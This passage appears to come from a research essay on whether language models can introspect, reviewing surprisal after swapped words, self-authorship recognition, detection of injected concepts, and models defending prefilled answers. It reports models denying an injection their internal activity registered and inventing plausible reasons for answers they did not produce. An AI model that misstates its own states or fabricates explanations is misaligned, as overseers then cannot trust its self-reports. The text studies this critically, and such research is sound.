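*s* = −ln *p*(*x* given all the text before it)

Less probable tokens have higher surprisal: a token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 1% has 4.6 nats. Cetoli averaged the surprisal of the eight tokens after the inserted word, excluding the word itself, which the model had not chosen. In all 19 models, this average was higher than for an unaltered answer to the same question, by between 0.06 and 0.54 nats, so the tokens the models went on to write were typically about 6% to 40% less probable.

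The smallest increases may not mean much. The word after "the" is usually a noun, and nouns are harder to predict than most words, so surprisal might be slightly above average there even in an unaltered answer. A better baseline would be the eight tokens after each "the" in the unaltered text. Cetoli acknowledges that continuing the unaltered version alongside each swap would be more thorough.

The larger increases are harder to dismiss, but the models that showed them did not remark on the odd word more often. The model with the largest increase, gpt-oss-20B, remarked on it in 13% of its replies. Mistral-Small-24B had the second largest increase (0.40 nats) and remarked on it in only 3%. Qwen2.5 14B remarked on it most often, but its increase was only 0.18 nats.

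Similarly, people's pupils widened at some swaps they did not report. In both cases, a measurement picks up a mismatch that is missing from the answer. But a rejected photograph is wrong only because the person picked the other one, whereas "scarf" in place of "the" is odd in anyone's sentence and would raise a model's surprisal even if a user had written it. Cetoli did not test the same substitutions in text by someone else, so the rise in surprisal is no evidence that the models registered a change to their own words.

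How predictable a model finds a text carries some information about who wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models, all trained as assistants, read answers by each of the five. Every model was more certain about what came next when it was reading its own answers. Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference before its assistant training. But the models do not seem to use surprise to judge authorship. Altering only the part of Llama's internal activity that tracked surprise and uncertainty did not change its verdict on whether someone had prefilled the answer, while altering all the other activity changed the verdict fully.

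*Latent Introspection* provides a closer parallel to the pupils. It tested whether a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could detect concepts injected into its earlier activity. Unlike with "scarf", the text itself contained nothing odd. The model denied any injection in its written answers, but its internal activity contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection might work raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9% and increased its false positives by only 0.6%.

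### Explaining an inserted answer

A model's fluent defense of an answer that someone else inserted shows that the model can justify that answer, but not whether it would have given it. Researchers can check by deleting the insertion and running the same prompt a few hundred times, which they can't do with a shopper choosing jam. If the inserted answer turns up in a third of the runs, the model might easily have written it, so not objecting is hardly a failure. Wang and colleagues needed their seven rewordings to rule out this possibility.

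We also can't learn much from the defence about how the model explains answers it did produce. In Shkolnikov's game, models gave reasons for options that random sampling had picked, and those reasons can't explain why the sampling landed on a particular option. But when the prompt supplied both a secret choice and a reason for it, the models reported the reason they had been given. The same model can evidently repeat a real reason if there is one and make one up otherwise, and both may read equally well.

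To test explanations of genuine answers, researchers would have to change whatever produced the answer and see whether the explanation changes too. Lindsey counts a model's report about itself as introspective only if it shows this kind of dependence. The planted words met that requirement in one respect, since they changed whether the model said it had meant the word. But the model still invented its reasons for thinking of bread.
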